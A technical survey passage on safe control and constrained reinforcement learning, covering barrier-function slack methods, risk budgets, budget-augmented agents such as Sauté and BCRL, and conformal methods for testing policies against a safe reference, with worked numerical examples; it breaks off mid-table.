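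Two-stage methods don't need a weight that trades safety off against the task. The first stage finds the smallest slack that makes the conditions possible to satisfy, without considering the desired action. The second holds that slack constant and finds the permitted action closest to the desired one. The robot near the wall can slow down, so the first stage gives zero slack even when the desired speed is 20 metres per second.

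Chen and colleagues use this approach in their Projected Safe Set Algorithm. Their conditions differ slightly from the barrier condition. Once part of the robot is too close to an obstacle, that part must move away at a minimum speed, which was 0.5 metres per second in the experiments. For the wrist between two shelves, the smallest relaxation, measured by the sum of squares, reduces both required speeds to zero. The wrist then stays level between the shelves, and the second stage can slide it out.

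Chen and colleagues compared the two-stage method with one-stage slack in eight simulated tasks, in which a Unitree G1 humanoid reached for targets among 5 to 50 obstacles. They tried the one-stage method with slack penalty weights from 1 to 900,000. At low weights, it followed the targets more closely by violating the safety conditions. Higher weights made it safer, but beyond some point they only worsened its tracking, and the best weight varied between tasks. The two-stage method balanced safety and tracking well in all eight tasks without tuning. A third version, which sent the original command to the robot whenever no safe action existed, led to collisions. Chen and colleagues also used the two-stage method on a real robot whose operator was moving objects inside a cabinet.

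The method still requires a decision about which conditions matter most. It gives them all equal weight, so brushing against a shelf counts as much as hitting a person. It also minimises the violation only at the present moment, and the action it selects may not lead back to safety.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) addresses recovery from outside the safe region. Its first stage plans several steps ahead and minimises the total slack along the plan, with extra weight on the slack at the end. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (2022) explains that, if this extra weight is large enough, the minimum total is itself a barrier function. The system then returns towards the safe region from any state in a known surrounding area. The first stage depends only on the current state, so it can run in parallel with the task controller. The 2021 proof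 uses a model without disturbances, and *A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems* (2025) aims to account for them.

### A risk budget for an autonomous vehicle

Two-stage methods try to minimise every violation. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) instead allows occasional poor steps and limits how often they occur. In its simulations, a car follows a recorded route while pedestrians cross it. The barrier function is the distance to a pedestrian minus three metres.

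The budget is a count of steps, not a probability of collision. At each step, the controller calculates the residual

r = dh/dt + κh

which shows by how much the action beats the barrier condition. A step is good if r is at least 1 and bad if it is lower. A bad step may still satisfy the condition, for example with r = 0.5. In the main tests, the budget allowed one bad step in any five.

Chang and colleagues work out how bad that one step may be. The worst case is a bad step at the end of the window, because the car then has no time to recover before the window closes. If r never falls below −v, a car that starts the window in a safe state also ends it in one when

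v ≤ μ + μ² + μ³ + μ⁴

Here μ = e^(−κT), where T is the step length. Their value of v, 3.8, corresponds to steps of about 0.02 seconds and a window of 0.1 seconds. The guarantee applies only at the end of the window, so if the bad step comes first and the car is already at the boundary, the car can briefly come about eight centimetres too close.

The car normally uses a barrier filter that treats the measured positions as exact and puts a quadratic penalty on slack. When the budget runs out, it switches to a more cautious filter, which samples 10 possible positions for the car and 10 for the pedestrian and limits the average residual shortfall over the worst 5% of the 100 combinations. Chang and colleagues tested two rules for switching. The quality trigger switches as soon as the number of bad steps reaches the budget. The feasibility trigger also waits until the solver fails to find a solution.

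The hardest test had three pedestrians, whose measured positions could be wrong by up to five metres in each direction. A run was successful if the car always stayed more than 2.8 metres from every pedestrian. The table shows the results of 300 runs, with distances averaged over the successful ones.

| Controller | Successful runs | Closest distance to a pedestrian | Average distance from the route | Computing time per step |
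|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter only | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 22 ms |
| Cautious filter only | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 56 ms |
| Feasibility trigger | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 24 ms |
| Quality trigger | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 26 ms |

The cautious filter kept almost twice the 5.8 metres that Chang and colleagues consider sufficient. Switching used up much of that spare distance and brought the car closer to its route. It also raised the number of failed runs from about 6 to 12 with the quality trigger and to 18 with the feasibility trigger. With 300 runs, the smaller increase could be due to chance, but the larger one probably isn't. The averages leave out failed runs, which makes the ordinary filter look better than it was, because it failed in a third of its runs.

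In 300 runs across scenarios with one, two and three pedestrians, the car's cautious filter was active in about 1% of steps with the feasibility trigger and just under 3% with the quality trigger. Raising the residual required for a good step from 0.1 to 2 made the car switch slightly more often but didn't increase the success rate. One possible reason is that the formula also raises the permitted size of a bad step, from 0.38 to 7.6.

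The guarantee is weaker than the term "risk budget" may suggest. It assumes that the number of bad steps stays within the budget, but switching filters can't ensure this if no good action is available. It also assumes a cap on each violation, while the ordinary filter, as Chang and colleagues write it, penalizes slack but doesn't cap it. The ordinary filter also computes its residuals from measured positions, which in this test could be metres from the true ones.

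### Giving a learning robot only safe actions

A robot that learns by trial and error will try many unsafe actions, and a filter has to correct each one. ATACOM, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024), instead converts every action the learning algorithm can choose into a movement that respects the constraints. As the robot nears a boundary, the same action produces less and less movement towards it.

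ATACOM keeps track of the distance left to the boundary, μ. Liu and colleagues call μ a slack variable, but it is really the spare margin. In a one-dimensional example, the robot moves at a fraction

α/√(1 + α²)

of the commanded speed, where α grows with the distance. It is either βμ, the linear version, or e^(βμ) − 1, the exponential version. The constant β has a role similar to that of κ, as these examples show:

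| Setting | Share of commanded speed at 1 m | Share at 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, β = 0.3 | 29% | 3% |
| Linear, β = 3 | 95% | 29% |
| Exponential, β = 3 | almost 100% | 33% |

Liu and colleagues compared these versions in a simulation where a robot had to go around a circular obstacle to reach a target. They trained it 25 times with each setting, and it never hit the obstacle. But with the linear version and β = 0.3, it could move only slowly near the boundaries, so it failed to reach the target in time. Larger values of β and the exponential version gave better results, but they require more frequent control updates because the permitted speed changes more sharply with distance and the robot may overshoot between updates.

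The zero-collision result depended on an accurate model and a stationary obstacle. In another test, a simple hand-written controller used ATACOM to avoid ten obstacles that moved in circles at up to the robot's top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90% of runs when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities. The success rate fell to 64% when the robot estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and to 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary at each step. Even with exact velocities, the robot sometimes had no safe action because several obstacles closed in at once.

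A simulated air-hockey task shows how model error can look like better performance. Liu and colleagues varied the robot arm's top speed in ATACOM's model from 50% to 150% of the true value. Higher values led to faster shots and more goals, but also generally to more violations, because the arm couldn't carry out the movements that ATACOM calculated to be safe. With the correct value, violations occurred in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because the update rate was limited and the arm tracked commands imperfectly.

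They then trained a real arm for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours. The initial policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real table. By the end of training, the arm scored in 71%, and the largest constraint violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero.

ATACOM originally slowed movement away from a boundary as much as movement towards it. With the linear version and β = 0.3, a robot 10 centimetres from a wall would back away at only 3% of the commanded speed. This restriction reduced performance without making the robot safer.

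The method in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) checks whether an action would bring the robot closer to each boundary and ignores the constraints for boundaries the robot wouldn't approach. With a perfect model, the safety guarantee is the same as when every constraint is applied.

The two versions were compared on simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 training runs for each method. The directional version learned faster and generally performed better by the end of training. Its violations could be higher early in training but were usually similar or lower, partly because the robot could leave the boundary quickly. In the most complex air-hockey task, its faster movements may have caused small violations, since the model left out the motors' forces and the low-level controller. The directional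 version also performed well with smaller values of β, so a designer could keep a wider margin from the boundary with little loss in task performance.

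## Training agents that track their remaining safety budget

Barrier filters and ATACOM require a model of how a machine moves and where its boundaries lie. An agent that learns by trial and error may have neither, and receives only a reward and a safety cost after each action, so its designers have to build the safety limit into training. The usual method adds an adjustable penalty for harm. Later methods also tell the agent how much of its safety budget is left, so that it can save the budget for when risk is most useful.

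### A price that overshoots

In Lagrangian training, the agent maximises reward minus λ times the safety cost. After each round of episodes, the training program adjusts the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − ℓ))

Here C is the policy's average cost, ℓ is the limit and η sets the speed of adjustment. If the cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and the agent becomes more careful. If there is spare margin, λ falls and the agent takes more risk. The process is in balance when the cost equals the limit and λ equals the shadow price.

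Training may circle this balance without settling. Suppose the limit is 5 units of damage per episode, the balance is at λ = 10, and η = 1. In each round, the policy's damage falls by one unit for every unit of λ above 10 and rises by one for every unit below. Training starts at λ = 10 with a policy that does 9 units of damage:

| Round | Average damage | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 14 |
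| 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 10 |

In round 2, the damage is back at the limit, but λ is still 14 because of the earlier excess, so the policy becomes more careful than the limit requires. By the end of round 4, λ has fallen to 6, and the policy starts taking more risk again. Round 7 repeats round 1. Average damage over the six-round cycle is exactly 5, although the policy does 9 units of damage in a third of the rounds.

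The swing would be more abrupt in the ten-step mission, because a small change in λ around 117 switches the best policy between taking every step fast and taking every step carefully.

Even after training settles, a policy can meet an average limit while breaking it in many episodes. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum, where better performance meant a higher safety cost. The Lagrangian agent favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others. In another task, Point Goal, a robot had to reach a target near a hazardous area with a safety cost of at most 20 per episode. The Lagrangian agent's average cost during training was 19.2, but at least a tenth of its episodes had a cost of 52 or more. The problem was the choice of an average limit, since even an agent that ignored the cost averaged only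 16.2, which left the multiplier little to correct.

### Margins that shrink as the agent learns

The swings themselves are easier to fix. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, propose an algorithm called FlexDOME that changes Lagrangian training in two ways. It aims for a cost of ℓ − ε, where the safety margin ε shrinks during training, and it damps the multiplier. For a cost limit, the update becomes

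λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(C − ℓ + ε)

with λ kept between zero and a fixed maximum. The factor 1 − ητ pulls λ back towards zero, so old violations lose their influence. The agent also receives a bonus for varying its actions, which discourages abrupt changes of policy. Both the bonus and the damping fade as training goes on.

Zuo and colleagues judge the result by its strong violation, which adds up every policy's excess over the limit and gives no credit for margin in other episodes. In the six-round example, the ordinary total is zero, because excess and margin cancel, but the strong violation is 8 per cycle. They prove that in each episode, once the margin is small enough for some policy to satisfy the tightened limit,

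violation ≤ max(0, learning error + damping error − ε)

The safety margin ε can't shrink faster than the errors it covers, but it can't stay large either, because the bound on lost reward grows with ε. In the paper, ε is roughly proportional to t^(−1/6), where t is the number of episodes so far, so halving the margin takes 64 times as many episodes.

With this schedule, the total strong violation stays nearly constant however long training lasts, while the total lost reward grows no faster than T^(5/6) over T episodes. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees for the final policy had bounds on strong violation that grew as T^(6/7) or faster. Zuo and colleagues also prove that, when the settings are chosen for a desired accuracy, the policy eventually stops violating the limit and earns close to the best possible reward.

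A "nearly constant" violation can still be large. The proof allows the worst possible violation throughout an opening phase, and its bound on the length of that phase grows with at least the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. The limit also still applies only to each policy's average cost, so individual runs can exceed it.

The experiments used small, randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, and repeated each test five times. FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while two earlier algorithms oscillated and accumulated violations. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME lost slightly more reward than the better of the two. Without damping, it also oscillated. However, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too cautious, so these results provide little evidence about the margin that the proof requires.

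### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A policy that sees only its surroundings can't tell whether it has already used most of its allowance. Sauté RL, the method of Sootla and colleagues, adds the remaining budget z to what the agent observes. At the start of an episode, z equals the limit, and after each step

z ← (z − cost)/γ

where γ is the discount factor for safety costs. The division converts the budget into the next step's units, because discounting makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.9, for example, an agent that has 10 units and spends 1 has 9/0.9 = 10 units for the discounted future. The experiments used γ = 1, which makes the update plain subtraction. Once z is negative, the agent receives a fixed penalty in place of its usual reward. The method changes only the environment, so it works with most reinforcement-learning algorithms.

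A short episode shows why z matters. A delivery robot may do at most 6 units of damage. It first crosses a crowded hall, which costs it between 1 and 6 units with equal probability. It then chooses between a shortcut (reward 4, damage 2) and a detour (reward 1, no damage). At a final door, it can push through (reward 6, damage 3) or wait (reward 2, no damage). The best plan depends on the budget left after the hall:

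| Budget z after the hall | Best route | Best action at the door | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Shortcut | Push | 10 |
| 4 | Detour | Push | 7 |
| 3 | Detour | Push | 7 |
| 2 | Shortcut | Wait | 6 |
| 1 | Detour | Wait | 3 |
| 0 | Detour | Wait | 3 |

With 2 units of safety budget left, the robot should take the shortcut, because 2 units aren't enough for the door. With 3 or 4, it should save its budget for the door. It earns 6 on average. A robot that can't see its remaining budget z must always take the detour and wait, because z might be zero, and it earns only 3.

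Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study damage that arrives in whole units, with a limit that must hold in every run. They prove that policies based on the current state and the remaining budget can reach the best achievable reward, which policies based on the state alone can miss.

### The Sauté experiments of 2022

Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and, in their main tests, ran each trained policy 100 times. On a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, they added the budget to three standard algorithms, PPO, TRPO and SAC. None of these agents exceeded the limit of 30 in testing, while the Lagrangian versions sometimes did. Sootla and colleagues describe this as safety with probability one, but 500 runs without a violation can at best show that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

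The agents varied greatly in how much of their safety budget they used. On the double pendulum, with a limit of 40, one version of Sauté had an average cost of 38.2, and 95% of its runs had a cost of 39.4 or less. It used almost the whole budget without relying on low-cost runs to offset high-cost ones. When Sootla and colleagues hid z from the agent, its costs fell well below the limit and its performance dropped, as with the delivery robot. On Point Goal, Sauté's average cost during training was only 0.2 out of 20. It earned a reward of 2.77, compared with 2.96 for the Lagrangian agent, a difference smaller than the variation within each method.

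In theory, the limit is certain to hold only when the penalty for exceeding it is infinite. With a finite penalty, even a perfect optimiser may risk exceeding it. If an action adds 4 units of reward and has a 1% chance of bringing a total penalty of 200, the expected penalty is only 2, so the agent takes the action. Very large penalties can also make training less reliable. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty setting from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high cost, but settings of 10,000 and above produced more of them, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training.

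The limit is the starting value of the remaining budget z, so an operator can change it without retraining the policy. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 complied better with limits of 40 and 80 than agents trained only at 60.

### Starting with a smaller budget

Sauté doesn't prevent violations during training. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) noticed that agents trained with smaller budgets had smaller bursts of violations early on. Their method, Simmer, therefore starts with a strict budget and raises it in stages. In tests, the budget rose from 10 to 15, 20 and finally 25. Like FlexDOME's margin, this keeps the agent furthest from the final limit at the start of training, when it has learned the least.

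A fixed schedule can't react if the agent struggles, so the researchers also built two automatic schedulers. One compares the observed cost with the planned budget and adjusts the next budget in proportion to the current and accumulated differences. The other learns by trial and error whether to raise, keep or lower the budget. It receives the highest reward when it lowers the budget after an unsafe round or raises it after a very safe one.

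On the pendulum, both schedulers reduced the number of episodes that violated the limit compared with a constant budget, although an initial burst of violations remained. On six harder tasks with simulated robots, Sootla and colleagues added the fixed schedule to a Lagrangian method that already had a steadier multiplier. Rewards stayed similar, and costs during training were generally lower. The schedule required more training because the agent in effect learns a series of policies. They also found that on the pendulum, adding z to the state was enough to nearly eliminate violations of an average limit, so the automatic schedulers were unnecessary in that case. Simmer has no proof of safety.

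### When luck changes the budget

Subtracting each cost from the budget suits a limit that applies to every run. Under a limit on average cost, it can leave an agent with no permitted action. Suppose the limit is 7 and an action costs 1. The action leads with equal probability to an easy situation, which adds no further cost, or a hard one, which adds at least 8. The lowest expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, so the action is acceptable. But subtraction leaves a budget of 6, which is too small for the hard situation.

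Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, published in March, solve this with a different update. They first estimate V(s), the lowest expected future cost from situation s, and Q(s, a), the lowest expected cost if the agent starts with action a. The agent may take only actions with Q(s, a) ≤ z, and its next budget is

z′ = V(s′) + (z − Q(s, a))/γ

Without discounting, the agent in the example has z − Q = 7 − 5 = 2 units of spare margin. It gets 8 + 2 = 10 units in the hard situation and 0 + 2 = 2 in the easy one. The average is 6, the same amount that subtraction would leave. The update also prevents the mistake of the underwater vehicles in calm water, which used the full average allowance when their situation needed less.

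The proof follows from the definition of Q, which is the immediate cost c plus γ times the average of V(s′). For any permitted action,

c + γE[z′] = c + γE[V(s′)] + z − Q(s, a) = z

Applying this at every step shows that the expected future cost never exceeds z, but an individual run can still go over. In the example, an unlucky run may cost 11 and a lucky one 3.

The resulting method, BCRL, learns from recorded data without trying new actions. Brahmanage and Kumar tested it on 38 simulated tasks, with three seeds, three cost limits and 20 episodes for each combination. They used plain subtraction for the nine driving tasks, where outcomes are predictable, and the new update for the rest. BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks, and Brahmanage and Kumar report that it outperformed every competing method on 16. It still left substantial margin, using an average of 57% of the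 limit across the 21 tasks in the largest group and 81% on the driving tasks. Costs again varied widely around the averages. On one task, the mean cost was 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10.

They also trained agents to steer ships, using about two years of vessel tracks from the Singapore Strait. The cost counted close encounters, within 555 metres of another vessel. In crowded conditions, each method ran 100 simulated voyages for each of three seeds:

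| Ship's controller | Rate of close encounters | Voyages that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human captains | 30% | 100% |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% |

The earlier methods CAPS, LSPC and CCAC can also adapt to different budgets. BCRL lost the least performance of the four, but its improvement over the captains is hard to interpret because it failed to complete 12% of its voyages. The other ships also replayed their recorded tracks, so they couldn't react to the learning agent the way real ships would.

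### Spending whatever is left

Tracking the remaining safety budget helps an agent stay within its limit but gives it no reason to finish with budget left over. A unit of saved budget is worth the extra reward it could earn later. At the last step, saved budget has no value, so an optimal agent takes any extra reward that the remaining budget allows.

Suppose the delivery robot can cut a corner after the door, which earns a reward of 0.01 and causes 1 unit of damage. In the earlier table, the robot finished with an unused unit when z was 4 or 1. Now it uses that unit to cut the corner, so every episode ends with exactly 6 units of damage. Average damage rises by a third of a unit, and average reward rises by 0.003.

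Castellano and colleagues give an even simpler example. At each step, an agent either takes an action that brings a reward and one unit of damage, or ends the episode safely. For any positive reward, the best policy is to take the damaging action until the budget is gone and then end the episode.

A designer can change this by charging a price for each unit of damage and keeping the hard limit as well. The robot then accepts damage only if the reward exceeds the price. The rewards below leave out the price itself:

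| Price per unit of damage | Average reward | Average damage after the hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.003 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 6.00 | 2.17 |
| 1.2 | 5.67 | 1.83 |
| 1.4 | 5.00 | 1.33 |
| 1.6 | 3.00 | 0 |

Even a damage penalty of 0.1 stops the robot from cutting the corner, with almost no loss of reward. At 1.4, pushing through the door is no longer worthwhile, and at 1.6 neither is the shortcut. Unlike the multiplier in Lagrangian training, this penalty doesn't have to enforce the limit, because the budget does. A badly chosen penalty can reduce performance or waste margin, but it can't permit more than 6 units of damage.

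### A price that depends on past spending

Some agents work continuously, with no final step and no fresh budget. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, published in September, study this case. The quantity they add to the state is the running overspend x, which rises when the cost is above the permitted average and falls when it is below. The agent's reward at each step becomes

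r + Φ(x) − Φ(x′)

where x′ is the new overspend and Φ is a penalty that is zero while x is negative, then curves upwards, and finally rises in a straight line. The slope of Φ is the price of further overspending. Over a run of 32,000 steps, it climbs from zero to its maximum as the overspend reaches √32,000, or about 179 units. The maximum is at least twice the shadow price, so a large overspend never pays in the long run.

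Over the whole run, the Φ terms cancel in pairs, leaving total reward minus the penalty on the final overspend. This gives the method an advantage over a multiplier λ, because each change in λ alters the reward the agent is learning from, and therefore the value of every situation. Here the penalty for using safety budget changes with x, but the rule for calculating it stays fixed.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the total overspend grow no faster than √T over T steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Making a run four times as long roughly halves the bound on average overspend per step. Earlier practical algorithms for the same general setting had bounds that grew as T^(2/3). In an experiment of 32,000 steps, repeated ten times, the new method lost less reward and overspent less than the most recent of them. Two older algorithms overspent at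 a steady rate throughout. But with the new method, a run ten times as long takes about 300 times as much computation.

This method doesn't penalize the agent for using up a surplus, so the incentive to do so remains. As with other limits on an average over time, an agent that stays under the limit early on can cause more harm later. A designer who wants to preserve some of the surplus would have to make Φ slope upwards below zero too.

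### Errors in the cost signal and in learning

All of these methods control only the harm that the cost signal measures. If a sensor misses a fifth of the damage, an agent that appears to be exactly at its limit is actually 25% over it. Agents that use most of their margin are the most likely to exceed their limits this way. The double-pendulum agent, whose measured average was 38.2 against a limit of 40, would really average about 47.7, while the Point Goal agent, at 0.2 against a limit of 20, would still be far below its limit.

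FlexDOME's guarantee covers random noise in the cost signal, because the noise averages out over many measurements, but it doesn't cover a consistent bias. Both its proof and the September 2026 proof allow for errors in the agent's estimates of how the environment behaves, but the September 2026 proof assumes that the agent knows the exact cost of every action. Both proofs apply only to problems with a finite number of situations, require knowing how much margin some safe policy could keep, and don't cover the errors of a large neural network.

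Sauté's guarantee applies to a perfectly optimised policy, so it doesn't hold when there is learning error. The counter z remains accurate even if the policy is poor, because the program calculates it directly from reported costs. In BCRL, learning errors affect the budget itself. If the agent in the example with a limit of 7 estimates Q as 3 instead of 5, the update makes the budget two units too large, and the average cost can reach 9.

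Castellano and colleagues show that when a limit must hold in every run, the smallest budget an action needs depends only on which outcomes are possible and which of them cause damage. An agent can therefore misjudge the probabilities and still get this budget right, as long as it doesn't overlook a possible outcome. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that finding those outcomes requires some actual damage. In their simplest setting, the agent permanently drops an action the first time it causes damage. An action that causes damage 1% of the time takes 100 tries on average to expose, or 200 if the sensor misses half the damage.

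## Testing a more ambitious policy against a known safe one

Designers often have a reference policy, an existing policy that they know satisfies the constraint, such as the one now in service. It may run at 2% risk under a 5% limit, and training may have produced more ambitious policies that could earn more by using the remaining three percentage points. The designers want to adopt one of these policies without exceeding the limit, but they don't know how risky the new policies are.

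### Why a candidate that looks safe may not be

Suppose training produces 20 candidates and every one of them violates the constraint in 6% of runs. The designer tests each on 200 independent runs and passes any candidate with an observed rate of 5% or less, which means at most 10 violations. A 6% policy has 12 violations on average, but it has 10 or fewer about 34% of the time. The probability that all 20 candidates fail the test is

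(1 − 0.34)²⁰ ≈ 0.0002

The designer will therefore almost certainly find a candidate that looks safe, even though none of them are. The candidate that looks safest typically has about six violations, an apparent violation rate of 3%.

Each of the 20 estimates is unbiased, but using the results to choose among the candidates introduces bias, because the one with the lowest observed rate has usually had good luck. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, connect this with the "optimizer's curse" in decision theory, where the option with the best estimate tends to do worse than estimated. Choosing the candidate with the highest reward among those that pass doesn't help. Extra risk often brings extra reward, so this rule favours policies that exceed the limit and passed by luck.

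### Accepting a policy only on fresh evidence

The simplest remedy is to choose a candidate first and then test it on new runs. The designer calculates an upper confidence bound on its violation rate, as for any finished policy, and accepts the candidate only if the bound is below the limit. The table compares this rule with the naive one for a 5% limit and 200 runs per candidate.

| Rule | Most violations allowed | A 6% policy passes | A 3% policy passes |
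|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate at most 5% | 10 | 34% | 96% |
| 95% upper bound below 5%, one candidate | 4 | 0.6% | 28% |
| The same, corrected for testing 20 candidates | 2 | 0.04% | 6% |

The stricter rule rejects nearly all the unsafe policies, but it also rejects most of the safe ones. More data solves this problem. With 1,000 fresh runs, the single-candidate rule allows up to 38 violations, and a policy with a 3% violation rate passes about 94% of the time.

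The correction in the last row is necessary because testing many candidates on fresh data and keeping whichever passes reintroduces the bias. A policy just over the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing a 95% test, so with 20 such policies the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%. Retesting one rejected policy until it passes causes the same bias. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) divides the permitted error equally among the candidates, which gives the two violations in the table. *SNPL* (2025) first shortens the list of candidates in a way that limits the bias, then corrects the bounds for the policies that remain. If none passes, it returns the existing policy.

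*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses a similar fallback for language models that generate N answers and return the one with the highest score. It raises N above 1 only if a bound that holds for all values of N at once shows an improvement. All of these rules keep the reference policy unless there is strong evidence for a change.

In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (September 2026), Lu and Yi train a simulated agent by trial and error to cross eight states, choosing a safe or a risky action in each, with at most a 13% chance of a violation. Training aimed for 12.3% to leave room for error. They then picked one of the 250,000 policies from the training run at random and tested it on 602,267 new runs. The observed violation rate was 12.62%, close to the true rate of 12.60%, which the problem was small enough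 to calculate exactly. Adding a margin of 0.175 percentage points for sampling error gave an upper bound of 12.79%, below the 13% limit, so they accepted the policy. If the bound had been above 13%, the algorithm would have returned "unresolved", which means only that the evidence is insufficient.

### Checking all policies with one set of data

Lu and Yi also offer a way to choose a policy after seeing the data, without a fresh test. They put the confidence bounds on the environment instead of on the policies. The learner samples the outcome of each action in each situation many times and works out the ranges of outcome probabilities consistent with the samples. If all these ranges contain the true probabilities, a risk calculation that assumes the worst values within them gives an upper bound on the risk of every policy, including one the designer picks because its results look good.

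The calculation tracks the remaining safety budget b and works backwards from the last step. If q(s, b, h) is the bound on the probability of a violation from situation s at step h, then

q(s, b, h) = max over p of Σ p(s′) × q(s′, b − cost, h + 1)

where s′ is the next situation and p ranges over the probabilities that the samples allow. At the end, q is 1 if the budget is overspent and 0 otherwise. Lu and Yi call the result a Bellman distributional certificate. They round the starting budget down and each cost up, so that rounding can't hide a violation.

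The certificate is very cautious when data are scarce. Lu and Yi tested it on a simulated electricity network with a storage battery, where the chance of excessively overloading the power lines could be at most 15%. With their settings, an outcome that occurs in 4% of 1,000 samples is treated as having a probability of up to 11%. With 5,000 samples, the figure falls to 7%. These errors build up over the 48 steps of the calculation. With 1,000 samples or fewer for each situation and action, all 60 trials were unresolved. With 1,500, 59 trials returned a policy, and with 5,000, all 60 found the best of the 145 candidates. All 599 policies returned across the sample sizes satisfied the limit.

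In the battery problem, the best policy earned only 0.3% more than the one the method had returned with fewer samples, and finding it reliably took 4.4 million simulated steps. The method also requires a simulator that can start from any situation, a finite list of situations, and a known cap on how many outcomes an action can have. Searching for the best certified policy can be very slow on large problems.

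### Conformal risk control

Testing a new policy on a real machine causes some of the violations that testing is meant to prevent. If the policy has a 6% violation rate, 1,000 test runs produce about 60 violations. Prinster and colleagues avoid this by estimating the new policy's risk from runs the reference policy has already made. Their method extends conformal risk control, which chooses a single setting, such as how strict a filter should be.

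*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) starts from n past cases with a loss between 0 and B for each. It adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss and picks the least strict setting at which

(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_n + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The expected loss in the next case is then at most α. To see why, suppose the designer could include the real next case in the average. Any of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the next one, so keeping their average at or below α would also keep the expected loss of the next case there. The designer doesn't know that case's loss and uses B in its place, which can only make the chosen setting stricter. If a stricter setting never increases the loss, the guarantee still holds.

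With 200 runs and a 5% limit, this rule allows nine violations, while the fresh test allowed four. The rule allows more because it limits the risk only on average, over many repetitions of the whole procedure.

The last step of the proof fails when a stricter setting can increase the loss, and the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B. Prinster and colleagues encountered this problem in medical question answering. A language model's answer contains several claims, and a filter removes those the model has little confidence in. The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. If one of five remaining claims is false and a stricter filter removes a true one, the loss rises from 20% to 25%.

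Their version starts at the strictest setting and relaxes it step by step, stopping before the first setting that fails the test, so a lucky low estimate at a looser setting no longer affects the choice. The guarantee gains an extra term that depends on how much the chosen setting changes when one past case is replaced. Angelopoulos's *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) independently bases a guarantee on a similar kind of stability.

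In the medical experiment, Prinster and colleagues set limits from 0.5% to 10% on the share of false claims and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. Their method stayed within every limit and kept at least as many true claims as two earlier methods, often many more. One of those methods, Learn Then Test, gives a stronger, high-probability guarantee, so it should remove more claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the answers and also labelled the claims by comparing each one with a reference answer, so the limits apply to the errors it could detect.

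### How Conformal Policy Control limits a new policy

In policy control, the designer adjusts how often the agent takes each action. The agent doesn't know how the world will respond to an action, but it does know how likely each policy is to take it. Suppose a warehouse robot can make each trip at one of three speeds, and the designer has records of 1,000 trips under the reference policy:

| Speed | Reward | Reference policy | New policy | Likelihood ratio | Recorded violations |
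|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 4 in 800 trips |
| Brisk | 2 | 15% | 30% | 2 | 6 in 150 trips |
| Fast | 3 | 5% | 50% | 10 | 10 in 50 trips |

The likelihood ratio is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the reference policy's. The new policy goes fast ten times as often, so each recorded fast trip should count ten times in an estimate of its risk. Reweighting all the violations in this way gives

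(4 × 0.25 + 6 × 2 + 10 × 10)/1,000 = 11.3%

The reference policy has a 2% violation rate and an average reward of 1.25. The new policy earns an average reward of 2.30, but its violation rate is far above a 5% limit.

Conformal Policy Control creates a range of policies between these two by capping the ratio at a number β. The probability of each action becomes proportional to

min(new probability, β × reference probability)

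With β = 1, the three values are 20%, 15% and 5%. They add up to 40%, so dividing by 0.4 gives probabilities of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. A very low cap reproduces the reference policy, and a very high one leaves the new policy unchanged. The cap also limits the weight of any one record. A fast trip has a weight of 10 under the full new policy but only 2.5 when β = 1.

The designer then raises the cap from its lowest value and re-estimates the risk after each increase. As in conformal risk control, the estimate includes an imaginary trip that ends in a violation. Here, that trip has the largest weight any trip could have.

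| Cap β | Careful, brisk, fast | Average reward | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80%, 15%, 5% | 1.25 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 67%, 25%, 8% | 1.42 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 50%, 38%, 13% | 1.63 | 4.5% |
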